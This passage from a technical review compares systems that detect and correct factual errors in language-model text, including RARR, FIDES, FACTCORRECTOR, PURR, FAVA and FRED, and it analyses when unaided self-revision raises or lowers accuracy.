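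The systems nearly tied on the first two datasets, but they behaved differently. For reasoning passages, sentence queries found support for 42.3% of the text before editing, compared with 37.0% for questions. Editing then added 0.8 points with sentence queries and 7.6 with questions. This pattern is consistent with confirmation bias, since searching for a claim in its own words tends to find pages that repeat it, and a system has nothing to correct if it finds only pages that agree.

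Gao and colleagues illustrate the bias with the peach example, in which only a search with the neutral question returned an article that contradicted the sentence about California. But the sentence was correct. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *California continues to lead U.S. peach harvest*, California produced 475,000 tons in 2022 and South Carolina 67,400. An editor that followed the article favouring South Carolina would have made the sentence false.

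The example is a bad one, but the argument still holds, because a search with a neutral question can at least return contrary evidence. However, RARR keeps only one snippet for each question, so a single bad article can lead to a wrong result.

Removing Wikipedia from the search results lowered F1AP on factual answers from 67.2 to 64.3 with question queries and from 67.1 to 60.3 with sentence queries. On reasoning passages, the losses were smaller, at 2.0 and 3.4 points respectively. Sentence queries may depend on finding a page with similar wording, which Wikipedia often has. Questions are therefore the safer choice for text on subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly.

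### Where RARR goes wrong

RARR worked best on claims about distinct things, such as a film, a person or a major historical event, and on errors in names and numbers. It did worse on general or abstract claims, such as the one about video games and electricity. Searches for evidence on these claims tended to return pages on related subjects.

Some bad edits came from evidence that seemed relevant but was about something else. In one case, RARR mistook a channel that had shown reruns of a programme for its original broadcaster and changed the text to match. A snippet that names a channel seems to answer which channel a programme was on, and the disagreement check tests only whether the answers match.

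In other cases RARR corrected a premise but left the conclusion unchanged. For example, it corrected a statement about Homer Simpson's fingers but not the later reasoning step that depended on it. RARR edits to fit one snippet at a time and never checks whether the whole passage still makes sense. Sentence-level attribution scores barely reflect this problem, because the corrected sentence can receive full credit even if the later reasoning no longer follows from it.

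The editing prompt contains both kinds of mistake. One of its seven worked examples changes the founding year of the Indian company Phoenix Mills from 1854 to 1905, but keeps the next sentence, which gives the company a history of over 160 years. Another changes the producer of the song "(I've Had) The Time of My Life" to Michael Lloyd, based on a snippet that mentions only a remix by him. These examples may have contributed to the failures, since PaLM had only seven edits to learn from, but this is unclear.

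RARR also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, including invented details that no web page mentions, because it edits only when a snippet contradicts the text. All seven worked edits replace one detail with another rather than deleting it.

As a result, about 57% of sentences in factual answers, 69% in reasoning and 72% in dialogue still lacked full support after RARR had revised them. A reader who sees five sources under a passage could easily assume that they cover all of it. Gao and colleagues recommend showing readers which parts have no support.

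RARR did more harm than good on summaries of news articles. It lowered the automatic attribution score from 18.3 to 16.9, and F1AP was 28.6, compared with about 31 for the unedited summaries. These summaries often concern little-known people, so a search for where John Doe lives may return evidence about a different John Doe.

RARR raised attribution only from 18.5 to 18.9 on long explanations in the style of an online forum. Many of these texts were opinions, and others rested on a false premise and needed a complete rewrite, which RARR's limit on edits rules out. LaMDA's reviser, which makes much larger changes, got a higher F1AP on the forum-style texts (35.1 against 31.7). RARR did a little better on explanations of exam questions from 57 subjects, gaining 3 to 5 points of attribution, but it couldn't handle mathematical reasoning.

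### The gap to editing by hand

Gao and colleagues edited 30 factual answers by hand, and their edits had an F1AP of 93.6, compared with 57.0 for RARR. They judged their own edits and the sample is small, but those limitations can't explain a gap of nearly 37 points.

Almost all of the gap between RARR and the hand edits is in attribution. Preservation was 88% for the hand edits and 83.1% for RARR, so people had to change nearly as much text as RARR did. With full attribution and the same preservation, RARR's F1AP would have been about 91. Matching the hand edits on preservation alone would have raised it only to about 58.

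Better search would probably have closed much of the gap. Gao and colleagues suspected this, and a later comparison also suggests it. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared models that cite sources while writing with models that add or check citations afterwards. On four datasets, retrieval quality was the main influence on attribution for both approaches.

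RARR's scores are dated, since they measure what PaLM, LaMDA and GPT-3 could do in 2022. The larger PaLM got better results, which is one reason to expect a current model to do better with the same prompts. But some of the weaknesses come from the procedure, and a stronger model wouldn't remove them. It would still get one snippet per question, edit only when the snippet disagreed with the passage, and never check the finished passage as a whole.

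Later researchers criticised different parts of the procedure. Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023), in *PURR*, found that some of RARR's edits to the factual answers lowered their attribution. Yan and colleagues reran RARR with newer models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, and blamed its questions, which were often irrelevant or missed facts in the text. FACTCORRECTOR, from Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, instead gives its reviser a report on the whole answer.

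## Later fact-correcting editors

RARR writes questions about a passage, finds a snippet for each one, and edits the passage when a snippet contradicts it. Most later systems keep this outline and replace one or two of the steps, so their results help show which steps matter.

### Checking claims separately

Chain-of-Verification, a prompting method from 2023, works without a search engine. The model drafts an answer and writes questions to check its facts. It answers each question separately, without seeing the draft, because a model that can see its draft is likely to repeat the draft's mistakes. It then revises the draft to match the answers. All the answers come from the same model, so this is unaided revision and can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know.

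CRITIC, published in 2024, adds search to the revision process. According to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, who use it as a baseline, the model writes a query, revises its answer using the results and its earlier attempts, and repeats this before choosing the most plausible answer. CRITIC treats the answer as a whole, so a single query may leave most of the claims in a long answer unchecked.

*RAC* (2024) splits the answer into atomic claims, retrieves documents relevant to the question, corrects the false claims and revises the answer to match. If the model already had documents in its context when it wrote the answer, most of the claims are right, and running the correction step on all of them may introduce errors. In that case, RAC verifies the claims first and corrects only those that fail. RARR's disagreement check has the same purpose, but it compares a snippet with the whole passage.

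### Searching with claims instead of questions

FIDES (Yan et al., 2025) changes how RARR looks for evidence. In the paper's example, an answer calls Mount Rainier one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes because so many people live nearby. One of the questions a RARR-style system generated to check this answer was how tall the mountain is, though the answer never mentions its height.

FIDES first prompts a model to split the answer into sentences and replace pronouns with names, since a search for "It is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes" could return pages about any volcano. It then splits each sentence into atomic claims and searches Bing for each one. Like RARR, it keeps only the most relevant snippet from the pages it finds. If the snippet conflicts with the claim, a model edits the answer. In the example, the answer puts Mount Rainier in Oregon, and FIDES changes this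 to Washington.

The last step joins the snippets for all the claims in a sentence, so that the joined text can support the whole sentence. The sentence about danger needs evidence that the volcano is dangerous and that many people live near it, and this evidence may come from different pages. Auto-AIS, the automatic attribution score, compares a sentence with one snippet at a time, so neither snippet would be enough alone.

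Yan and colleagues tested both systems on 150 questions from each of several datasets. The table gives automatic attribution before and after editing, with GPT-3.5 as the model.

| Questions | RARR | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 0.619 → 0.645 | 0.801 → 0.799 |
| Mintaka | 0.539 → 0.624 | 0.671 → 0.684 |
| Natural Questions | 0.508 → 0.556 | 0.665 → 0.681 |
| StrategyQA | 0.281 → 0.325 | 0.479 → 0.490 |
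| HotpotQA | 0.384 → 0.519 | 0.608 → 0.617 |

On all five datasets, FIDES scored higher before editing than RARR did after it. Editing raised FIDES's score by at most 0.016 and lowered it slightly on WebQSP, from 0.801 to 0.799. RARR gained more from editing on every dataset. FIDES's advantage therefore came from finding and joining evidence rather than from rewriting. Someone who only wanted sources for an answer could have skipped the editing step with almost no loss on this measure.

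Much of the advantage comes from the choice of query. When the researchers used questions as queries again but still joined the snippets, attribution after editing fell by between 0.077 and 0.186, depending on the dataset. Dropping the instruction about pronouns lowered attribution by less than 0.02, but it lowered evidence precision, the share of the retrieved text that supports something in the answer, by up to 0.077.

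Yan and colleagues suggest that editing helped so little because the checker missed small errors or the editor introduced new ones. A third possible explanation is confirmation bias, because FIDES searches with the answer's own claims. RARR seemed to have the same problem when it searched with whole sentences. The attribution score could be high before editing and rise only slightly afterwards whether the search was good or biased.

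The editing model also made a difference. Yan and colleagues report "abnormal" editing in 43.75% of cases for GPT-3.5, 35% for Gemini 1.0 and Llama 2 70B, and 20% for Llama 3 70B. They don't define "abnormal", but it seems to refer to test set-ups in which a score fell after editing (43.75% is exactly 7 out of 16), so the figures are probably not error rates for individual edits. For the final version of FIDES, they chose GPT-3.5 to split the answers and Llama 3 to edit them.

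### Weighing sources that disagree

Unlike RARR, FACTCORRECTOR, from January 2026, collects several sources for each claim and combines them in a probabilistic graph. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the answer into atomic claims and replaces pronouns with names.
2. The system searches Google for each claim and keeps text from the top three results.
3. A model judges whether each source supports a claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it, and gives a probability for that judgment. Sources can also support or contradict each other.
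4. The graph combines these judgments into a probability that each claim is true.
5. Claims above 0.5 count as true and claims below 0.5 as false. A claim at exactly 0.5 is unverified.
6. The reviser receives the original answer, the false and unverified claims, and every source linked to a false claim.
7. The system scores the revision. If factual precision (the share of claims that the evidence supports) has risen, it keeps the revision and may start another round. If not, it keeps the previous version and stops. It also stops once precision reaches a threshold set in advance.

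The graph assigns a probability to every possible combination of true and false:

P(x) = (1/Z) × f₁(x) × f₂(x) × ... × fₘ(x)

Here x is one combination, such as "the source is right and the claim is false". Each f weights x by how well it fits one piece of information, and Z scales the results to add up to 1. Claims start at 0.5 and reliable sources at 0.99.

Suppose that one reliable source contradicts a claim with a probability of 0.9, and the graph gives a weight of 0.1 to the combination in which the source and the claim are both true and 0.9 to each other combination. The claim's probability then falls from 0.5 to about 0.11. If a second reliable source supports the claim with a probability of 0.7, and the weights work in the same way, the claim's probability rises to about 0.22, but the claim still counts as false.

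A claim with no linked source stays at its starting value of 0.5, so "unverified" usually means that the search found nothing relevant. FACTCORRECTOR instructs the reviser to remove unverified claims.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues illustrate the method with an answer that makes five claims: two true, two false and one unverified. They give its factual precision as 0.42, although two out of five would be 0.40, and they don't explain the difference. The reviser receives the two false claims, seven sources relevant to them, and an instruction to drop the unverified claim. The revised answer contains one wrong claim and scores 0.93.

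If 0.93 is the share of correct claims, an answer with one wrong claim must have about 14 claims, nearly three times as many as the original. Revised answers did tend to be longer. When the system used Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, on a set of forum questions, the average answer grew from 8 claims to 15 and precision rose from 0.70 to 0.93. Adding seven supported claims without correcting anything would have raised precision to about 0.84. This rough calculation from averages suggests that more than half of the improvement could have come from new claims rather than corrections.

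### FACTCORRECTOR against RAC and CRITIC

The forum questions come from VELI5, a dataset that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built for training and testing fact-correcting systems. Its 17,522 examples start from questions on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the answers are the forum's top-voted ones, and the other half are false answers that the researchers prompted Mixtral to write.

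FACTCORRECTOR generated the corrections in VELI5, although the paper calls them ground truth. In the human check of 30 corrections, FACTCORRECTOR fixed 67.4% of the false claims but lost more than a quarter of the true ones. A model trained on VELI5 may learn to make the same mistakes.

The table shows factual precision on 200 VELI5 test questions. "From memory" means the model rewrote the answer after a single prompt, without search.

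| Model | Original | CRITIC | RAC | From memory | FACTCORRECTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Granite 4.0 small | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

FACTCORRECTOR did better than CRITIC with all four models and better than RAC with three. (The paper's appendix gives its last score as 0.82.) But rewriting from memory did about as well with the first three models, with no statistically significant differences. The researchers suspect the models had seen similar forum threads in training. Rewriting from memory was much less reliable on biographies, where doing so with gpt-oss-120b lowered precision from 0.56 to 0.33.

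The paper's table of significance tests doesn't support its claim that near-zero p-values show FACTCORRECTOR consistently beating every other method. Across three datasets and four models, FACTCORRECTOR's gain in precision was significantly larger than CRITIC's at the 5% level in 9 of 12 comparisons, but significantly larger than RAC's in only 4. On biographies, none of the differences from RAC was significant. On history questions with gpt-oss-120b, RAC was clearly better, raising precision from 0.69 to 0.77 while FACTCORRECTOR left it almost unchanged. The circular scoring also probably favours FACTCORRECTOR.

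Another experiment tested over-editing by giving the systems 100 true statements, each with one document that supported it and one that contradicted it. The right response was to change nothing. With the same four models, FACTCORRECTOR kept the meaning of 60% to 87% of the statements, RAC 73% to 89%, and CRITIC 9% to 41%. CRITIC often failed to follow its instructions with these models.

The graph also needs a model call for every pairing of a claim with a source, so an answer with eight claims and three pages per claim could take 192 calls (8 claims × 24 pages) before any rewriting starts.

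### Training a small editor on damaged text

A small trained editor takes much less compute to run, but it needs pairs of false and corrected text to learn from. Damaging a good text is easier than repairing a bad one, so researchers can make these pairs by starting with good text and damaging it, as PEER did with drafts. PURR (Chen et al., 2023) applied the idea to facts, using a prompted model to add the errors.

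They began with about 6,000 questions on varied subjects. For each question, they searched the web and kept up to four highly relevant passages, which GPT-3.5 summarised into a clean text with known sources. They then prompted GPT-3.5 to corrupt the summary, giving it examples of mistakes language models tend to make, such as wrong dates, swapped names and wrong quantities. In one case, the new head coach of the Detroit Lions, an American football team, became an assistant coach, and his 23 years of experience became 19. Each example cost about four cents, or roughly $250 for the whole set.

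The researchers then trained T5-large, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, to recover the clean summary from the corrupted version and four passages. If a question had fewer than four good passages, they added less relevant ones, which taught the editor to ignore unhelpful evidence. The same pairs of clean and corrupted text could also serve as preference pairs for training a model to answer questions.

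PURR reads all the evidence at once and can combine sources in a single edit. One passage stated that France issued the first driver's licence in 1899 and that Massachusetts issued the first American one in 1902. PURR changed the dates to 1893 and 1903, using a different source for each.

The next table compares PURR with RARR on the passages from the original RARR tests. All scores are percentages computed automatically, and the preservation score is based only on edit distance.

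| Passages | RARR attribution | PURR attribution | RARR F1AP | PURR F1AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 44.7 → 53.8 | 44.8 → 59.8 | 67.2 | 72.2 |
| Reasoning | 37.2 → 44.6 | 36.9 → 47.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| Dialogue | 18.4 → 28.7 | 16.8 → 33.0 | 42.2 | 47.7 |

PURR scored higher on all three, although RARR used a model with 540 billion parameters. Before editing, the two systems' evidence supported about the same share of the text, so PURR's improvement, unlike FIDES's, came from the editor. PURR took about 2 seconds per passage on one graphics card, while RARR took about 40 seconds on dozens of Google's specialised chips.

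Even a better editor depends on the search for evidence. Chen and colleagues examined 20 factual answers that still had very low attribution after PURR edited them. In about 80%, the questions had missed a claim or the search had missed the best evidence. The editor caused the failure in only one case (5%). That passage credited James Marion Sims with the first caesarean section, in the US in 1846. The evidence mentioned an operation in 1610, and PURR changed the date to 1610 and the country to the UK but still credited Sims.

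### Different remedies for different errors

RARR and PURR correct errors by replacing them. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) argue that the right treatment depends on the kind of error, and they divide errors into six types.

| Type | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | He was born on 12 June (it was 24 June) | Replace |
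| Relation | He acquired the club PSG (it acquired him) | Replace |
| Contradictory sentence | He never captained Argentina | Delete |
| Invented | He is famous for his "airplane kick" | Delete |
| Subjective | He is the best player in the world | Delete |
| Unverifiable | He enjoys singing to his family | Delete |

The editor FAVA marks each error with its type and suggests a replacement where one is possible. To make its training data, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite Wikipedia passages as blog posts, tweets, speeches and other genres. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then inserted errors one type at a time, because ChatGPT confused the types when inserting several at once. This produced 35,074 examples for about $3,000. The researchers used them to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

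Tests of FAVA on biographies by three models measured the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. FAVA raised the score of ChatGPT's biographies from 66.7% to 70.0%, while ChatGPT, prompted to edit them with the same kind of retrieval, lowered it to 62.7%. FAVA also raised the scores of two weaker models, by 4.4 and 9.3 points. Deleting unsupported claims raises this score, so some of the gains may have come from deletion. In a separate check of 50 outputs, however, human annotators accepted 63.5% of FAVA's edits and only 17.2% of ChatGPT's.

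Better evidence helped here too. FAVA raised the score of one of the weaker models by 1.7 points with one retrieved document and by 4.5 with five. The gain was 7.6 points when the evidence always included the introduction to the person's Wikipedia article.

In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) used the same approach for financial text. They started with correct answers to questions about company reports and inserted errors in numbers, dates, names and relations, along with contradictory and unverifiable statements. They then trained four small models on up to 36,000 examples and compared them with OpenAI's o3. The paper also calls o3 GPT-4o, which is a different model, so it is slightly unclear which one they tested. Every system received the relevant part of the report, so none had to search for it.

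The best small model was Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters. It was better than o3 at detecting whether a passage contained an error, with an F1 score of 97.5 against 90.3. It also scored much higher than o3 at naming the type of error, partly because it followed the required format more consistently.

The editing results were different. Three models each judged how much of the text the report supported, and the unedited passages scored between 40 and 44. Passages edited by o3 scored 91.0, 94.5 and 90.4, and those edited by Phi-4 scored 91.4, 84.6 and 86.0. The largest lead for o3 came from o3-mini, a closely related model that may have favoured it. On FAVA's more general passages, though, all three judges scored o3 higher, by 7.5 to 14.2 points.

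### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Editors trained on planted errors may learn to recognise signs that an error was planted. Some of these errors are easy to spot. A false answer in VELI5 says that Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown creator of Bitcoin, stayed anonymous by using his real name. A sentence inserted into one of FRED's passages says that the money from a bond goes to "confidential environmental initiatives", a strange phrase for a company report.

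Mishra and colleagues asked people to judge whether the errors in 50 of FAVA's training passages were realistic. A passage scored 1 if at least half of its errors were realistic and 2 if all of them were. FAVA's passages, whose errors were inserted one type at a time, averaged 1.36, compared with 0.9 for passages whose errors were inserted all at once.

The mix of errors is also unrealistic. Relation errors make up 19.9% of FAVA's planted errors but only about 2% to 5% of the errors that annotators found in real answers. The real proportions of other types are uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One lists unverifiable statements as 6% to 10% of real errors, while another lists them as 40.3%. An even mix may still be sensible for training, since an editor trained on few relation errors might never learn to fix them.

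Test results suggest that planted errors are good enough for training these editors. PURR and FAVA were trained only on planted errors, and both improved text containing errors that models had made on their own.

But an editor that does well on one collection doesn't always do well on another. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used VELI5 to train an editor with 5 billion parameters and measured its relative gain in precision, which is the change divided by the average of the scores before and after. The gain on VELI5 was between 0.08 and 0.25, depending on which model did the scoring. It was between −0.04 and 0.05 on biographies, and between −0.28 and 0 on history questions. They conclude that the editor "generalizes reasonably well", but most of its benefit disappeared outside VELI5. Planted errors may not be the only reason, since half of its training answers came from people and all of them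 were replies to forum questions.

Planted errors are a much weaker test of an editor than errors that models make naturally. Phi-4 scored 93.6 at detecting invented statements that a model had planted in FAVA's data. On real answers, FAVA scored 16.7 for ChatGPT's invented statements and 52.2 for those of Llama 2 70B. The editors differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if planted inventions are easier to spot. Tsui's results with naturally made mistakes also suggest this. All the errors in FRED's tests were planted, so its high scores may not hold for real financial answers. Anyone training a small editor should test it on mistakes from the system it will correct.

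### Choosing a large or a small editor

A small trained editor makes the most sense for a large volume of similar text with reliable evidence available, such as answers about company reports, because it needs only one model call per correction and can run on modest hardware. Size still affects the quality of the corrections, however. FRED's best editor with about 4 billion parameters, a version of Qwen3, scored between 74 and 78 on financial passages. The unedited text scored 40 to 44, and o3 scored well above the small editor.

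For varied subjects, a prompted large model is the safer choice. The editor trained on VELI5 performed poorly, which shows that a small model may help little on unfamiliar material, whereas the full FACTCORRECTOR system kept most of its gains on biographies. The prompted model still needs to be capable. GPT-4.1 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, improved FAVA's general passages but barely improved the financial ones.

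In FRED, the small model was better at finding errors and o3 was generally better at fixing them. It may be possible to combine the two by having a small model check everything and send only the faulty passages to a large model for editing. Tan and colleagues didn't test this. The models they used are also now well behind the best available, and a current large model might detect errors better than o3 did.

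Whichever editor someone chooses, it is worth checking the search first, because a new editor can't make up for missing evidence.

### When to delete a claim

The editor should correct a claim when the evidence contains a replacement, as with Mount Rainier's state. It should delete a claim about something that doesn't exist, such as Messi's airplane kick, because there is nothing to replace it with.

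FAVA's rule of deleting whole sentences that contradict the evidence suits false statements that are incidental to the answer, but when the false statement is the answer, the editor has to rewrite it or state that it has no answer. For example, one answer in VELI5 was that no rainbow would form if sunlight were polarised. Deleting this would leave the question unanswered, so FACTCORRECTOR rewrote the answer to explain that a rainbow would still form but might look different.

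The hardest cases are claims for which the search finds nothing. RARR keeps them, and FACTCORRECTOR removes them, including any that are true but hard to find. Neither policy is right for every claim, because a failed search is weak evidence that a claim is false. Chen and colleagues describe a passage naming Bryce Dallas Howard as the voice of a character in the 2018 film *The Grinch*. PURR did not correct the error because the search had missed a page naming the real actor, Rashida Jones. Deleting the claim would have removed the error, but a second search with a different query could have corrected it.

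If a second search also fails, the editor should decide whether to keep the claim based on how much harm a mistake would do. It should delete an unsupported dose from medical advice, but it can keep an unsupported detail in a draft that a person will check, as long as it marks the detail as unsupported. It should usually remove opinions from an encyclopedia article, but not from a film review, which is meant to give them. After any deletion, the editor also needs to reread the rest of the text, since a later sentence may depend on the deleted claim.

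## Asking a model to improve its answer with no new information

Most of the editors described so far search for evidence before they change anything. Unaided revision takes less work, since one only has to send the model its own answer and ask for a better one. This could help even without new information, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how often it helps, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they ran their experiments.

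### Self-Refine and its critics

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model with three prompts. The first is for writing a draft, the second for giving feedback that points to particular phrases and proposes a concrete change, and the third for rewriting the draft. The third prompt includes the earlier drafts and comments so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The feedback and rewriting steps repeat for at most four rounds. In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and that the formula N(N+1)/2 could replace it, and the rewrite uses the formula.

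"Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" tested a loop in which a model gives feedback on its own answer and then rewrites it. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the paper reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, but its score on school maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so it rarely identified anything to fix.

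GPT-4's score for replies in a conversation rose from 25.4 to 74.6, the largest gain, but these numbers make the improvement look bigger than it is. They are the shares of a head-to-head vote won by the original and revised replies, so they add up to 100, and two equally good replies would have scored 50 each. Judges preferred the revised reply about three times in four.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. In one version, as in some earlier studies, a program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the revision as soon as they matched. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, with up to two rounds of revision.

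| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, program knows the answer | Revised, no outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Using the correct answers to decide which responses to revise makes the procedure look good, because the model never spoils a right answer and gets extra attempts at the wrong ones. The common-sense questions are multiple choice, so even random guesses among the remaining options would raise the score. Without access to the correct answers, accuracy fell in all four cases. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did so badly on common sense because the wrong options often seem relevant and a request to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. They also tried three different review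 prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none of them raised accuracy.

Huang and colleagues found a different problem in one of Self-Refine's tasks, writing a passage that uses 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly require every word, but the feedback prompt had the model identify which were missing. With these prompts, revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

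Kamoi and colleagues traced many other reported gains to the same two causes. Reflexion and RCI, two methods from 2023, used the correct answers to guide or stop the revision. Constitutional AI did not ask the model for a harmless answer until the revision step. For some Self-Refine tasks, the worked examples in the first prompt were wrong. The revised answers may still be useful despite a weak first prompt, but someone who wants a harmless answer or a particular set of words should ask for it at the start, and then see whether revision adds anything.

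A second pass also takes extra computation that could be used in other ways. Huang and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT criticise each other's maths answers for two rounds, producing nine answers in all. This reached 83.0% accuracy, while sampling nine separate answers and taking the most common one reached 88.2%.

These experiments showed that the models of 2023 were poor judges of their own reasoning. Kamoi and colleagues list tasks on which unaided revision can still work, such as naming politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately, as in Chain-of-Verification.

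### Fix rates and break rates

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first. The *fix rate* f is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the *break rate* b is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. After revision, the right answers are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

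accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a gives the change:

change = (1 − a)f − ab

Revision therefore helps only if (1 − a)f > ab, or equivalently f/b > a/(1 − a). If half the answers are right at first, the fix rate only has to exceed the break rate. If 90% are right, the fix rate has to be more than nine times the break rate, because there are nine right answers to break for every wrong one to fix.

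In an experiment by Stav and colleagues, the open model DeepSeek V3.1 answered 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. It got 27 right, or 13.5%. When it revised its answers, it corrected 30 of the 173 wrong ones (about 17%) and made 17 of the 27 right ones wrong (about 63%), which left 40 right, or 20.0%. The score rose despite the higher rate of new errors because the model started with far more wrong answers than right ones.

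This gain is weak evidence that the model recognised its mistakes. If the questions had five options each, random guessing would also score 20%. The paper marks the result as statistically significant, but a two-sided test on the 30 answers corrected and 17 made wrong gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the result passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test for improvement.

Setting the change in accuracy to zero gives the break-even starting accuracy, f/(f + b). If f and b stay the same, revision helps a model that starts below this level and harms one that starts above it. The next table gives break-even accuracies calculated from counts or percentages reported by Stav and colleagues and by Zhang.

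| Model and task | Right at first | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 17.3% | 63.0% | 21.6% | +6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 16.0% | 27.3% | 37.0% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.7% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
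| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 73.7% | 0% | 100% | +17.9 |

The two Llama models had the same fix rate, but the larger one had a much lower break rate. Revision still lowered the larger model's score because 89.3% of its first answers were right, leaving few to fix. The smaller model's starting score of 17.4% is suspiciously low for school maths. Zhang warns that limits on answer length and the way a program extracts the final number can change measured scores. Some of the smaller model's 25.5-point gain may come from fixing badly formatted answers rather than bad reasoning.

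The break-even figure assumes the rates stay the same as accuracy changes, but they probably don't, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes tend to be harder ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models fixed their own errors at a higher rate than stronger models. If that pattern holds, stronger models have both fewer wrong answers to fix and a lower chance of fixing each one.

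Zhang found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Drops were most common on the yes/no reading questions (20 of 28 combinations) and less common on school maths (10 of 28) and questions about cause and effect (9 of 26). Zhang also tried five revision prompts with 11 models on the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, while prompts that pushed the model to switch its answer changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

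A system can also lower the break rate by keeping its earlier versions and returning to the previous one if a revision seems worse. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) estimates how likely each version is to be wrong, partly by sampling five new solutions and seeing how far they agree. With GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks, this system reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 77.1% without the option to go back and 67.5% for majority voting over five answers. The comparison favours the system, because Wu and colleagues built the test by planting the three types of error that the system looks for.

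The formula gives fixes and breaks equal weight. Zhang's more general version multiplies the breaks by a weight, which should be high if users have already acted on the first answer or if nobody will check the second.

### Which tasks benefit

In June 2026, Stav and colleagues tested whether the type of task could explain the conflicting results. They gave five models six benchmarks and had each model revise its own answers with no outside feedback. The benchmarks included logic puzzles known as SAT problems, which list conditions such as "x1 is true or x15 is false". The model has to find values for the variables that satisfy every condition. One example has 19 variables and 40 conditions. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions.

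BIG-Bench Extra Hard contains 23 kinds of reasoning problem. The table lists those with written answers separately from those with multiple-choice answers. The other benchmarks are Humanity's Last Exam and three word games. Scores are percentages except in Wordle and Codenames, which each have their own point system.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
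|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| Extra Hard, written | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| Extra Hard, choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
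| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

(The last column combines two models, because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro did Humanity's Last Exam, Wordle and Hangman.)

Scores rose in 31 of the 35 comparisons, and the paper marks 19 of the gains as significant. Scores on the logic puzzles improved most consistently, and revision removed about two-thirds of the errors there on average. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. On the exam and the Extra Hard problems, models did this to as many as 13.25% of all answers.

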